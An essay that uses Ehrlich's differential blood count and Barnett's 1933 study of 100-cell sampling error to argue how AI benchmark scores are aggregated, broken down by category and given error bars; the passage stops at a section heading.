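# Ehrlich's Differential Blood Count as a Precedent for Reporting AI Benchmark Scores by Category

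## Total counts, differential counts and benchmark scores

A differential blood count is a laboratory test that measures how many white blood cells of each type are in a blood sample. Doctors usually order it as part of a complete blood count, which also covers red cells and platelets. The test dates to 1879, when the German physician Paul Ehrlich began using dyes to tell the types apart. Before then, doctors could count a patient's white cells but had no practical way to count each type.

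AI developers face a similar choice when they publish test results. They can give one score for the whole test or separate results for each kind of task, group of people or kind of mistake. The blood count looks like a precedent for separate results, since medicine started with a single number, learned to split it and has kept the split for more than a century. Whether the precedent holds is an open question. The two kinds of table look alike but use different arithmetic.

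### Counting white blood cells

White blood cells are part of the immune system, and normal blood contains five types. Neutrophils, which attack bacteria, make up roughly 50 to 70% of an adult's white cells. Lymphocytes, whose numbers often rise in viral infections, make up another 18 to 42%. Monocytes make up 2 to 11%, eosinophils 1 to 3%, and basophils at most 2%. Laboratories set their own normal ranges, so the exact limits vary.

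The total count is the number of white cells of all types in a given volume of blood, often a microlitre (a millionth of a litre). A laboratory gets it by dissolving the red cells and counting what remains. Even the total depends on telling cell types apart, because immature red cells that still have a nucleus resist the dissolving solution, and some instruments count them as white cells. *A Methodical Approach to Interpreting the White Blood Cell Parameters* (Doig and Thompson, 2017), a guide for laboratory staff, therefore puts checking the total first, because if the total is wrong, every conclusion that follows from it is wrong too.

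For a differential count by hand, a technician spreads a drop of blood on a glass slide, stains it and classifies 100 white cells under a microscope. This gives percentages. Turning a percentage into a number of cells takes one multiplication:

absolute count = total count × share of the type

Modern analysers instead count the cells of each type first and then calculate the percentages. Three invented patients show why a doctor needs both the total count and the percentages.

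| Patient | Total count per microlitre | Neutrophil share | Absolute neutrophil count |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8,000 | 60% | 4,800 |
| B | 8,000 | 5% | 400 |
| C | 2,000 | 60% | 1,200 |

Patients A and B have the same unremarkable total, but Patient A is healthy and Patient B has a dangerous shortage of neutrophils. Doctors class a neutrophil count under 500 as a severe shortage because the body then has little defence against ordinary bacteria. Patient B also has 7,600 white cells of the other four types. The usual upper limits for those types add up to only about 5,000, so at least one type must be in excess. The total looks normal because this excess offsets the missing neutrophils.

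Patient C has the opposite problem, a low total count. The neutrophil share is the same healthy 60% as patient A's, but that comes to only 1,200 neutrophils, below the usual lower limit of about 1,700. A report that gave only percentages would not show this, so the differential count can add to the total count but can't replace it.

Percentages can also suggest a shortage where there is none. Suppose a patient has 4,000 neutrophils and 2,000 lymphocytes per microlitre, leaving the rarer types aside, and a bacterial infection raises the neutrophil count to 14,000. Lymphocytes fall from a third of the cells to an eighth, although their number hasn't changed. Doig and Thompson describe a real case of this kind, a six-year-old girl with a fever and a total count of 16,000. Her lymphocyte percentage was too low and her monocyte percentage too high, but the absolute counts of both, 5,300 and 1,100,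 were normal. Only the high neutrophil percentage matched a real abnormality. Doig and Thompson therefore recommend diagnosing from absolute counts.

### Benchmarks and aggregate scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which developers and outside testers score AI systems so that they can compare them. In the simplest kind, the tasks are questions with known answers and the score is accuracy, the percentage that the system gets right. If the questions fall into categories, the aggregate score S is a weighted average of the accuracies:

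S = Σ wₖaₖ

aₖ is the accuracy in category k, wₖ is the weight of that category, and Σ sums the products over all categories. The weights add up to 1. Often nobody chooses them deliberately, and each question counts once, so a category's weight is its share of the questions. The main alternative is a macro-average, which gives every category the same weight however many questions it has.

A hypothetical benchmark has 900 questions on general knowledge and 100 on dangerous combinations of medicines. Model X gets 80% right in both categories. Model Y gets 88% of the general questions right and 8% of the medical ones. If every question counts equally, Y scores 0.9 × 88 + 0.1 × 8 = 80%, the same as X. A macro-average, which weights the two categories equally, gives X 80% and Y 48%. A hospital choosing between the two models would want to see the accuracy for each category. Researchers call publishing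 these separate accuracies disaggregated evaluation.

The shares play different parts in the two formulas, although the example resembles that of patients A and B. The share of neutrophils is a finding about the patient, whereas the weight of a benchmark category depends on how many questions of that kind someone wrote or collected, or on a later decision about how to average them. Only the accuracy is a finding about the model. An aggregate score can therefore rise or fall because the test changed, even if the model did not.

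### Success rates on OpenAI's research tasks

OpenAI's researchers hand much of their work to coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs over many steps. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November 2026, estimates how often these agents finish a task without human help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the estimated success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI also gave rates of 79% for monitoring training runs for problems and 25% for writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users.

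The 46% is for October and for tasks of a single length. The 79% and the 25% are activity rates for 1 August to 18 October, and EconoTimes gives no task length for them, so they can't be read as a breakdown of the 46%. Using the three figures to calculate that monitoring made up 39% of the work would be meaningless, because it would assume that they all describe the same tasks and that agents did only these two activities.

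Someone deciding which jobs to give an agent this week still learns more from the gap between 79% and 25% than from the 46%.

The formula also shows that S can change with the weights even if every accuracy stays the same, which makes the rise from 23% to 46% harder to interpret. OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed what they assign to the agents, and The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) pointed out that better choices about what to delegate could explain part of the improvement. If agents did only the two activities above, with rates fixed at 79% and 25%, the overall rate would be about 36% if monitoring made up a fifth of their tasks and 52% if it made up half.

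Something like this may have happened, though the evidence is mixed. OpenAI's earlier *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) reported that the use of agents for monitoring runs increased markedly between January and August. More monitoring would tend to raise the overall success rate. But the same post described researchers delegating more high-level and long-running work, which would tend to lower it, at least if tasks of all lengths are averaged together. Success rates by activity for both March and October, along with each activity's share of the tasks, would do much to show how much of the change came from better agents and how much from an easier mix of tasks.

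### A sum and an average

The first difference between the blood count and the benchmark is that the counts of each cell type add up to the total. Patient A's 4,800 neutrophils and 3,200 other white cells make 8,000. Doig and Thompson use this sum to check the laboratory's arithmetic. In the girl with the fever, 9,600 neutrophils (counting immature ones), 5,300 lymphocytes and 1,100 monocytes add up to her total of 16,000. Adding Model Y's accuracies of 88% and 8% doesn't give its overall accuracy, which is an average that lies between them at a point that depends on the weights.

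The percentages in a differential count add up to 100, so one can rise only if another falls. A better model, however, can improve its accuracy in every category at once, which also raises its aggregate score. Absolute cell counts can also rise together, as they did in a 53-year-old man whom Doig and Thompson describe, with a total of 19,300 and every cell type above its normal range. But the total cell count is a sum, whereas the aggregate score is an average, so adding a hard new category to a benchmark lowers the score even though the model can do everything it could do before.

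The closest match in AI to a differential count is therefore a count of errors by type, because these counts add up to the total number of errors. On the invented benchmark, models X and Y each make 200 mistakes. Model X makes 180 on general knowledge and 20 on medicines, while Y makes 108 and 92. A tester could also sort the wrong answers by what went wrong, for example by separating misread questions from invented facts. The counts would still add up to the total as long as each error was assigned to only one type.

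A category's share of errors can mislead in the same way as the girl's lymphocyte percentage. Suppose the developer of model X eliminates 160 of its general-knowledge errors through training, but the model still gets the same 20 medical questions wrong. Medical errors would rise from a tenth to half of all its errors, and a chart of error shares would seem to show a growing medical problem. As with blood counts, the remedy is to report the number of errors and the number of tasks along with the shares.

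A differential blood count is only loosely comparable to a count of a model's errors by category. The differential count includes every white cell in the sample, whether the patient is well or ill, while the error count leaves out every question the model got right. If a category had no errors, the error count alone could not show whether the model had answered a thousand questions in it or none.

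### Four questions for the cases

Whether a breakdown is worth having depends on what is being counted and who will use the result. Four questions help decide this for both blood cells and benchmark scores.

1. Does the total hide something that matters to a decision? Doig and Thompson work through three patients whose totals were all high, at 16,000, 19,300 and 45,000. The breakdown and the other findings pointed to infection or inflammation in the girl and to possible dehydration in the 53-year-old man. The third patient, a man of 68, had leukaemia. A doctor would treat these very differently. On the other hand, when the total and all the percentages are in their normal ranges, Doig and Thompson see no need even to calculate the absolute counts.

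2. Do observers sort the items alike? If two technicians put the same cell in different categories, the result depends partly on who was at the microscope. In AI there can be two judgements to make, what kind of task it was and whether the system succeeded. For its September figures, OpenAI had an automated classifier judge success and excluded tasks with an uncertain outcome. If hard tasks end in uncertainty more often than easy ones, leaving them out makes the agents look better than they are.

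3. Are there enough items in each category? In a count of 100 cells, patient B's 5% is five cells, and chance alone could easily have made it three or eight. A benchmark with 1,000 questions may likewise have only a handful in the category that a particular reader cares about. OpenAI left points based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users off its September graph of success rates, which avoids the flimsiest figures but also means that rare kinds of work may not appear.

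4. Do the categories vary separately? Counting neutrophils apart from lymphocytes pays off because one can collapse while the other holds steady. If all the types always rose and fell in step, any one of them would do for the rest. A model that does well on one kind of task often does well on others too, so a long table of accuracies may contain much less information than its length suggests.

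## How Ehrlich made white blood cell types countable

### White cells before staining

Doctors learned to count blood cells before they learned to sort them. In 1852 the German physiologist Karl Vierordt published a way to count the red cells in a measured volume of blood, and by 1900 laboratories generally used a standard glass chamber to count both red and white cells. To count white cells, they diluted the blood with weak acetic acid and a trace of violet dye, which made the nuclei easier to see.

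Microscopists also knew that white cells came in more than one kind. In 1846 the British physiologist Thomas Wharton Jones described "granule blood-cells" in several species, including humans. Kay (2016), in *Paul Ehrlich and the Early History of Granulocytes*, thinks researchers of this period had almost certainly seen eosinophils. Wharton Jones took the coarse granules for a phase in a cell's development. In the 1860s the German anatomist Max Schultze argued instead that coarsely and finely granular cells were separate types. He also watched them creep about and swallow particles on a warmed microscope stage.

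The types were partly known, but nobody could use them to examine patients. Ehrlich and Lazarus (1900), in *Histology of the Blood, Normal and Pathological*, blamed the reliance on fresh, unstained blood. It had to be examined at the bedside because it soon clotted and the white cells broke up, but the marks that Wharton Jones and Schultze had used to tell the cells apart were too subtle for bedside work. Ehrlich was promoting his own method, so some exaggeration is to be expected, but a famous mistake by the pathologist Rudolf Virchow supports him. Virchow, who discovered leucocytosis (a temporary rise in the number of white cells, often from infection), believed that the extra cells were lymphocytes from the lymph glands, when in fact they are mostly neutrophils.

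### From a drop of blood to a stained film

Ehrlich's method starts with a small drop of blood, usually from a fingertip. The doctor picks it up on a glass cover slip no more than a tenth of a millimetre thick and lets the slip fall onto a second one. If both slips are clean and flexible enough, the blood spreads between them by itself. The drop must be small because the upper slip floats on a large one. Pulling the slips apart leaves a thin film, which dries in 10 to 30 seconds and then keeps for months.

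Ehrlich then heated the film to fix its proteins, which otherwise would not take the dye properly. He used a copper plate with a gas burner under one end, so that the temperature fell steadily along the plate, and found the right spot for the film by dripping on liquids with known boiling points. For ordinary stains, half a minute to two minutes at about 110°C was enough, but some dye mixtures needed two hours. *The Diagnostic Importance of the Leukocytes in the Blood* (Thomas, 1902) describes a slow version in which Ehrlich moved the film to a hotter quarter of the plate every half hour. Thomas, a doctor in Georgia who had studied blood work in Vienna, explained that drawing the film through a flame, as bacteriologists did, was quicker but made the proteins clot and lose almost all their ability to take up dye.

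Ehrlich dried and baked blood to protect the granules in its cells, though he admitted that this looked like a crude way to study delicate cells. He suspected that each kind of granule had its own chemical composition. Water or alcohol might dissolve the granules, and the oxidising chemicals that microscopists used as preservatives might alter them. A dry film avoided both problems, so a difference in colour was more likely to come from the cell than from the preparation.

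The dyes were new products of the German chemical industry. The coloured part of the compound is an acid in an acid dye such as eosin and a base in a basic dye such as methylene blue. Acids and bases combine, so acid dyes stick to basic material in the cell and basic dyes stick to acidic material. Nuclei are acidic, so they take up basic dyes. Eosinophil granules take up eosin because they contain highly basic proteins, although chemists worked this out only after Ehrlich, according to *Analysing the eosinophil cationic protein*, a review of research on one of those proteins.

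Ehrlich tested the idea of chemical affinity by mixing dyes that would bind to the same tissue. Carmine alone turns a tissue red all over, though the nuclei show clearly. Adding an equally strong solution of ammonium picrate, which is yellow, turns muscle pure yellow and the nuclei pure red, because muscle binds the picrate more strongly and has nothing left to hold the carmine. If a related dye that binds even more strongly is used instead of the picrate, the nuclei lose their red too. A doctor could therefore apply several dyes to blood at once, and each would end up where it bound best. Staining with one dye after another had given inconsistent results, however carefully people controlled the timing and strength.

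Acid and basic dyes did not clearly distinguish the most common type of white cell. To mark it, Ehrlich wanted a neutral dye, a compound of an acid dye and a basic one. Such compounds barely dissolve in water, which makes them useless as stains, but he found that some dissolve when there is an excess of the acid dye. When he dripped methyl green, a basic dye, into a solution of orange G, an acid one, a coarse sediment formed, then disappeared as he added more orange G. After trying hundreds of combinations, he made the triacid stain, a mixture of these two dyes and a second acid dye, acid fuchsin. It colours a blood film in five minutes at most.

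The triacid stain colours red cells orange and nuclei greenish. A white cell with coarse copper-red granules is an eosinophil, and one with fine violet granules is a neutrophil. Ehrlich called neutrophils "polynuclear" because the cell's single nucleus, bent into an S or Z shape, can look like several, though he later conceded that the name was not wholly apt. Basophil granules stay colourless in this stain, so the cells look like almost white gaps, and a basic dye is needed to confirm them. Ehrlich called them mast cells, the name he had already given to similar cells in connective tissue.

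Ehrlich separated the remaining cells, which have no distinctive granules, by their size and nucleus. A lymphocyte is usually about the size of a red cell and has a round nucleus that nearly fills it. The "large mononuclear" cell, now called a monocyte, is two or three times the size of a red cell and has a pale oval nucleus set to one side. He placed a "transitional" group with notched nuclei between this type and the neutrophil, but later haematologists stopped using that category. A practised observer could sort several hundred cells in under 15 minutes.

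### When Ehrlich published

Ehrlich's first paper on these dyes appeared in 1877, while he was still a student. According to Encyclopedia.com's biography *Ehrlich, Paul*, this paper and his 1878 doctoral thesis described the tissue cells he named mast cells. He named the eosinophils of the blood in 1879. In *An Interactive Annotated World Bibliography of Printed and Digital Works*, Garrison, Morton and Norman list his 1879–80 paper, *Methodologische Beiträge zur Physiologie und Pathologie der verschiedenen Formen der Leukocyten*, as the origin of the differential count. In 1891 he collected his reports on the subject in a book, *Farbenanalytische Untersuchungen zur Histologie und Klinik des Blutes*. Garrison and colleagues say the book extended the differential count, and they credit Ehrlich's staining with distinguishing two kinds of leukaemia.

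Other accounts give different dates. Thomas wrote that Ehrlich devoted the years from 1887 to 1892 to the study of blood, but he started about a decade earlier. Arber and Orazi (2025), in *Classification of Myelodysplastic, Myeloproliferative, and Myelodysplastic/Myeloproliferative Neoplasms*, put his first staining of blood in 1877, but Kay dates the publication of the blood-film techniques to 1879 and 1880. Ehrlich and Lazarus dated an early passage about dried films to 1878 while disputing with a rival, Richard Altmann, who had first seen the importance of granules. Altmann's papers came ten years later, so an error of a year would not have affected the dispute.

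### What the types revealed

The clearest gain was in diagnosing leukaemia, a cancer of the blood-forming tissues. Before staining, doctors diagnosed it only from the ratio of white cells to red ones, which is about 1 to 500 in healthy blood. They treated leucocytosis (a raised white cell count) and leukaemia as stages of one process and drew the line between them at 1 to 50.

Stained films showed that leucocytosis and leukaemia differ in the types of white cell present in the blood. Infection mostly adds ordinary neutrophils. In myelogenous leukaemia, which involves the bone marrow, the blood also fills with myelocytes, immature cells that normally stay in the marrow. Ehrlich and Lazarus reported 50,000 to 100,000 myelocytes per microlitre in cases that were "in no way extreme". Myelocytes can also appear in severe pneumonia, but the most pronounced case they knew of had at most about 1,000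 per microlitre. They also described a leukaemia patient whom the old rule would have classed as having leucocytosis, because the patient had only one white cell to 200 red.

In lymphatic leukaemia, by contrast, lymphocytes make up most of the white cells. Arber and Orazi recount that, before Ehrlich's staining work, Virchow had divided leukaemias by whether they affected the spleen or the lymph glands, and Ernst Neumann had linked the disease to the bone marrow in 1869. Ehrlich and Lazarus objected to classifying by swollen organs, because the spleen can swell in either type of leukaemia. They instead classified by which tissue was multiplying, which they could identify from the cells in the blood.

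Even with the right categories, percentages could mislead doctors. Ehrlich had said that the number of eosinophils always rises in myelogenous leukaemia. Müller and Rieder disagreed after finding normal eosinophil percentages in their patients. Ehrlich and Lazarus then calculated the absolute counts for three of those cases. The percentages were 3.5%, 3.9% and 3.4%, all within the normal 2 to 4%, but the counts were about 14,000, 8,000 and 11,000 per microlitre, against a normal upper limit of 250. The other white cells had multiplied too, so the eosinophil percentages had hardly changed.

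Outside leukaemia, eosinophils were the best example of what a total count leaves out, because they are normally so rare that their number can multiply several times over with little effect on the total. Ehrlich and Lazarus cited a malaria patient who had 1,486 eosinophils per microlitre, 20.34% of the white cells, on the day after the last attack. Those figures imply a total of about 7,300, which is normal. Doctors found raised eosinophils in asthma, in many skin diseases and above all in people with parasitic worms. In trichinosis, a worm infection that people catch from undercooked meat, eosinophils could reach 68% of the white cells. The American physician T. R. Brown diagnosed an obscure case from the eosinophils and later confirmed it.

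Two types of white cell can change very differently in the same patient. In 1897, eosinophils made up 72% of the white cells of a patient with hookworm, a gut parasite. When the patient caught pneumonia, the figure dropped to 6 or 7% during the high fever, then climbed back to 54% afterwards. It fell to 11% once doctors had removed the worms. Pneumonia adds neutrophils, which lowers the eosinophil percentage even if the number of eosinophils stays the same. This may explain some of the first drop, as with the low lymphocyte share in Doig and Thompson's feverish girl. But for it to explain the whole drop, the total white cell count would have had to rise about elevenfold. The number of eosinophils must also have fallen, as Ehrlich and Lazarus found it usually does at the height of an infection.

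The total count was still useful, and for some predictions it was enough. In *The Leucocyte in Disease* (1896), the British physician Wansbrough Jones reported that two researchers had been able to predict deaths from pneumonia because the usual rise in white cells did not occur.

### Making the count routine

Doctors were slow to take up the method. Some twenty years after Ehrlich's founding paper, the Cambridge pathologist G. Sims Woodhead wrote in the preface to the English edition of Ehrlich and Lazarus that comparatively few of his colleagues could examine blood cells this way and that fewer still could interpret what they saw.

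Differential counts were becoming easier to do, though. By 1902 Thomas could have a stained film ready for the microscope within ten minutes, half of that time spent on heating. London chemists sold a newer stain ready mixed. *Eosinophilia* (1907), an article in the British medical journal *The Hospital*, explained how to spread a film by drawing a piece of cigarette paper along a glass slide. It also said that only a differential count could establish that eosinophils were raised.

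In *A Plea for Complete Differential Blood Count in All Original Examinations*, Maxwell (1917), a country doctor from Myra, Texas, asked his colleagues to do a differential count for every new patient, above all for children, whether or not the doctor suspected a blood disease. He thought early users of blood tests had paid too much attention to the total white cell count, especially when it was high, and called the total alone "of little value". He sorted cells by their nuclei, granules and staining but never mentioned Ehrlich, and he credited the discovery and sorting of white cells to a researcher named Nasse in 1835.

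By this time doctors in several countries had published the shares they regarded as normal in adults.

| Percentage of white cells | Wansbrough Jones, 1896 | Ehrlich and Lazarus, 1900 | Thomas, 1902 | Maxwell, 1917 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrophils | 70–75 | 70–72 | about 64 | 60–70 |
| Lymphocytes | 15–25 | 22–25 | not given | 22–34 (small and large) |
| Large mononuclear and transitional cells | 6 | 2–4 | not given | 2–8 (transitional only) |
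| Eosinophils | 1–5 | 2–4 | 1–3 | 2–4 |
| Basophils | very rare | at most 0.5 | not given | not given |

The figures agree well for eosinophils but less well for neutrophils. Maxwell's neutrophil range ends where Wansbrough Jones's begins, so a patient with 73% neutrophils would have counted as normal in London in 1896 and slightly abnormal in Texas in 1917.

Maxwell's main example was appendicitis. He said a patient with a white cell count of 7,500 and 90% neutrophils needed an operation at once, while one with a count of 15,000 and 80% neutrophils had a mild infection and good resistance. He was using a chart by a doctor named Gibson, which set the upper limits of normal at 10,000 white cells and 75% neutrophils and raised the neutrophil limit by one percentage point for every further 1,000 cells. At 15,000 cells the limit was therefore 80%, and a higher share meant a severe infection.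 Maxwell admitted that the chart's basis was arbitrary.

The example shows why it is hard to give a simple rule about which number to trust. The first patient has 6,750 neutrophils per microlitre and the second has 12,000, so the absolute count, which Doig and Thompson recommend for diagnosis, would make the second patient look sicker. Maxwell drew the opposite conclusion because he took the total as a measure of the body's resistance and the percentage as a measure of the infection. His idea is reasonable, but he gave no results from patients to show that surgeons who followed it did better.

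Maxwell's evidence for counting everyone's cells was also thin. In thirty days he and a colleague made more than forty differential counts and found 14 cases of raised eosinophils, with shares from 1.9 to 9.5%. His own table lists 2 to 4% as normal, so at least one of the 14 was not raised. They also examined ten stool samples and found parasites in eight. This suggests that worms were common in that part of Texas, but Maxwell didn't say how many of the eight came from patients with high eosinophils. If nearly everyone had worms, testing everyone's stool might have made more sense than testing their blood. But he claimed only that a high eosinophil count was a reason to look for parasites, not that it proved there were any.

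### Why the categories lasted

White blood cell types became countable partly because Ehrlich's categories came from a chemical reaction that other people could repeat. A doctor in Georgia could buy the same dyes as a professor in Berlin, follow the same recipe and see violet granules in the same kinds of cells. The dried film also lasted, so a second observer could check the first one's work, which was hardly possible with fresh blood.

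However, a repeatable result can still be an artifact of the stain. For years skilled observers, including the Viennese physician Edmund Neusser, saw extra granules around the nuclei of white cells and thought they were real. Ehrlich and Lazarus attributed them to impure dyes. The granules seldom appeared once a Berlin dye company began supplying the ingredients in purer, crystalline form.

Tests that did not depend on colour also supported the categories. In one of the best, Neusser himself studied a patient with pemphigus, a disease that blisters the skin, whose blood was rich in eosinophils. The fluid in the patient's blisters contained almost only eosinophils. Neusser then used an irritant to raise another blister on the same patient, and that one filled with neutrophils. The two kinds of cell came from the same blood but went to different places. Their granules also reacted differently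 to solvents. In rabbits, acid dissolves the granules of the cells that correspond to human neutrophils but leaves those of the eosinophils whole.

A benchmark category usually starts with much less evidence behind it. Somebody decides that a question is about law or arithmetic and labels it that way. An automated classifier can make the labels repeatable, but that doesn't show the category is real, since the granules produced by impure dyes were repeatable too. A better test, like Neusser's, is whether something changes the results in one category while leaving another unchanged or moving it the opposite way.

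The categories did not depend on Ehrlich being right about the chemistry. The pathologist Alfredo Kanthack argued that the so-called neutral dyes act as acid dyes, and that the fine granules of neutrophils stain readily with eosin if the film dries quickly. Wansbrough Jones found the same and called these cells "finely granular eosinophile". Ehrlich and Lazarus replied that the granules turn a weaker and different red in eosin, and that the triacid stain showed their true nature. Both sides were separating the same cells and got similar percentages for them, but they disagreed about what to call the cells and why they took the dye.

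Counting the cells also did not require knowing what they were for. In 1896 Wansbrough Jones considered the function of white cells in health obscure and did not know whether the types were distinct or were stages in the life of one cell. Ehrlich first thought the granules were products of the cell's metabolism. By 1883 he thought they carried its main function, but he returned to his first view after seeing a patient with severe anaemia whose neutrophils had lost their granules and were still alive. Doctors could use a high eosinophil count to look for worm infections even though the roles of the proteins in eosinophil granules are still not fully known.

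Interpreting a count correctly was much harder than making one. Thomas told his Georgia colleagues in 1902 that lymphatic leukaemia was the only disease that raised the lymphocytes, and that it always killed within a few months. Ehrlich and Lazarus had already described a chronic form that often lasts much longer. Maxwell later listed syphilis as another cause and gave 56% as the normal lymphocyte share for a one-year-old. A doctor who believed Thomas could have counted a healthy baby's cells correctly and still diagnosed a fatal leukaemia.

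## Barnett's 1933 test of the 100-cell count

Even a doctor who classified every cell correctly and knew what each type meant could get a misleading result, because 100 cells are a tiny sample of the tens of billions in a patient's blood. The next 100 cells from the same drop will contain a slightly different mix. Barnett's 1933 paper, *The Unavoidable Error in the Differential Count of the Leukocytes*, reported an experiment on how large these differences could be.

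Many doctors trusted the counts almost to the percentage point. Barnett, who worked at Stanford's medical school, quoted an article that told surgeons they could safely put off an operation for appendicitis if neutrophils made up 70% or less of the white cells, but should act at once above 80%. Maxwell's appendicitis chart had used even finer distinctions.

Kilgore had calculated in 1920 that blood with 50% lymphocytes could give counts from 35 to 65%, but he never checked this against real counts. Brandt checked a similar calculation, but with only six counts, which Barnett considered far too few.

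### One blood sample, counted 100 times

Barnett distinguished three kinds of error: mechanical errors from taking the blood and spreading it unevenly, errors of interpretation from the observer's judgement, and chance in which cells end up under the microscope. To isolate chance, he held the other two as steady as he could. He took a single blood sample, added a little sodium citrate to stop it clotting, and made fifty smears as fast as possible. One person then did 100 counts of 100 cells each on the better smears.

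| Cell type | Average share (%) | Lowest and highest count (%) | Observed spread (points) | Spread from the formula (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrophils | 50.5 | 37–60 | 4.98 | 5.00 |
| Lymphocytes | 28.0 | 14–38 | 5.05 | 4.49 |
| Large mononuclear cells | 16.6 | 7–27 | 4.22 | 3.67 |
| Eosinophils | 2.6 | 0–8 | 1.67 | 1.59 |
| Basophils | 0.5 | 0–3 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

The spread here is the standard deviation, which measures how far the counts typically lie from their average. Maxwell gave 22 to 34% as the normal range for lymphocytes, so some counts from the same tube of blood were below normal and others were above it.

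The last column comes from a short piece of probability theory. Score each cell 1 if it is a lymphocyte and 0 if it isn't. If lymphocytes make up a share p of the blood, a single score averages p, and its variance (the average squared distance from p) is p(1 − p). Averaging N independent scores divides the variance by N, and taking the square root gives the standard error, the typical size of the chance error:

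standard error = √(p(1 − p)/N)

For lymphocytes, the standard error is √(0.28 × 0.72/100), or about 4.5 percentage points. About 95% of counts should fall within two standard errors of the true share, and nearly all within three.

The observed spread was close to what the formula predicted for every cell type, though usually a little above it. Barnett attributed the excess to mechanical errors that he had failed to remove. For lymphocytes, a second source of error with a spread of about 2.3 points would explain it. The observer's judgement could also have drifted over the 10,000 cells, which would have had the same effect.

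The conditions were nearly ideal, so an ordinary laboratory would do worse. Chance may not be the largest problem, since observers also disagree about a cell's type.

### A rise from 70% to 80%

Barnett applied the theory to a patient with suspected appendicitis whose neutrophils rise from 70% to 80% in an hour, both times in a count of 100 cells. The infection seems to be getting worse. To find out whether chance could explain the rise, Barnett supposed that the blood had not changed and pooled the two counts, which gives p = 75%. Both counts contain chance error, so their variances add:

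standard error of the difference = √(0.75 × 0.25 × (1/100 + 1/100)) = 6.1 points

The 10-point rise is about 1.6 standard errors. Two counts of unchanged blood would differ by at least this much about one time in ten. Barnett required a difference of at least three standard errors before he accepted a change as real. Researchers today usually require about two, which is still more than the rise in this case.

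The two counts are therefore not enough to determine whether the patient is stable. If each count had covered 400 cells, the standard error would have been 3.1 points, and the same rise would have passed even Barnett's test.

### How many cells are enough

Barnett concluded that 100-cell counts are "practically without significance" and that a reliable count needs at least 400 cells. Chance error shrinks with the square root of the number of cells counted, so counting four times as many cells only halves it. Even at 400 cells, he put the largest likely chance error at 7.5 points.

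Barnett's verdict on 100-cell counts is too harsh. The hookworm patient's eosinophil share fell by about 65 percentage points during pneumonia, far too much for chance to explain. For the invented patient B, the count of 400 neutrophils per microlitre has a standard error of about 170. The true count may or may not be below 500, the limit for a severe shortage, but it is almost certainly far below normal. A 100-cell count can detect large abnormalities but is too imprecise for rules that depend on a few percentage points.

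A 100-cell count is also poor at finding rare cells. If 2% of a patient's white cells are blasts, very immature cells that can be a sign of leukaemia, the count will find none of them about 13% of the time. *Performance of automated slidemakers and stainers in a working laboratory environment* warns that people may then wrongly blame the observer or the slide.

Modern analysers typically classify several thousand cells. At 5,000 cells, the standard error for lymphocytes in Barnett's blood would be 0.6 points instead of 4.5. Yet CLSI's *Reference Leukocyte (WBC) Differential Count (Proportional) and Evaluation of Instrumental Methods*, a 2007 laboratory standard, uses counts by eye as the reference for judging analysers. In the previous edition, two trained observers counted 400 cells in all, so the reference was much noisier than the analyser's own count.

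Fuentes-Arderiu and Dot-Bach (2009) wrote in *Measurement uncertainty in manual differential leukocyte counting* that laboratories still made thousands of 100-cell counts by hand and did not usually report how uncertain the results were.

One argument for stopping at 100 cells is that a patient's real percentages vary from day to day, and that this biological variation outweighs the chance error even in a small count. *Variation and Information in White Blood Cell Differential Counts* (Juul, Pliskin and Fineberg, 1984) examined how the count's variation relates to its information. The argument's strength depends on the size of the biological variation. If a person's true lymphocyte share averages 28% and varies with a standard deviation of 6 points, counting 400 cells instead of 100 would take four times the work but reduce the combined spread only from 7.5 to 6.4 points. If the standard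 deviation were only 2 points, the combined spread would fall from 4.9 to 3.0 points.

The purpose of the count matters too. Biological variation makes it harder for a doctor to determine a patient's usual level. But a surgeon who suspects appendicitis is trying to detect a change in the patient's blood over the past hour, and a larger count makes that change easier to see.

### Error bars for benchmark scores

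Accuracy on a benchmark is also a percentage from a limited sample, so the same formula applies. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting the standard error beside every score. A model that gets 80% of 100 questions right has a standard error of 4 percentage points. With 400 questions and the same accuracy, the standard error falls to 2 points.

Category scores have more sampling error than the overall score. On a benchmark of 1,000 questions, a score of 80% has a standard error of 1.3 points. If a tester divides the questions into 20 equal categories of 50, a category score of 80% has a standard error of 5.7 points. A table of 20 such scores will show apparent strengths and weaknesses even if the model is equally good in every category.

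A blood count samples blood that exists in the patient's body, and a technician can draw more of it. Miller, by contrast, treats a benchmark's questions as a sample from an imagined, infinite population of similar questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also known as AI 800-3, explicitly distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is performance on all questions of the same kind.

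Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy need different error bars. For benchmark accuracy, the only chance error comes from the model giving different answers when asked the same question again. For generalized accuracy, the choice of questions is another source of chance error, so the error bars are wider. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary on the institute's website, two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Someone choosing a model for new work usually cares about generalized accuracy.

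The formula also assumes that the questions are independent, but many benchmarks ask several questions about one passage or translate one question into several languages. A model that misunderstands a passage may get every question about it wrong. Miller found that accounting for this dependence roughly tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test, from 0.44 to 1.34. DROP's 9,622 questions about 588 passages therefore give a score only about as precise as 1,000 independent questions would.

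The formula fails in very small categories. If a model gets 20 out of 20 questions right, p(1 − p) and the standard error are both zero, as if the model could never make a mistake. Yet a model with a true accuracy of 86% would get all 20 right about one time in twenty. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Position* that the usual error bars are too small for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) recommends the Wilson interval for right-or-wrong questions in small tests. For a perfect score on 20 questions, this interval runs from 84 to 100%. Arawjo's software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items.

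Most AI researchers don't get as far as choosing between methods. Arawjo cites a finding that only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers report any statistics.

### Two models, one set of questions

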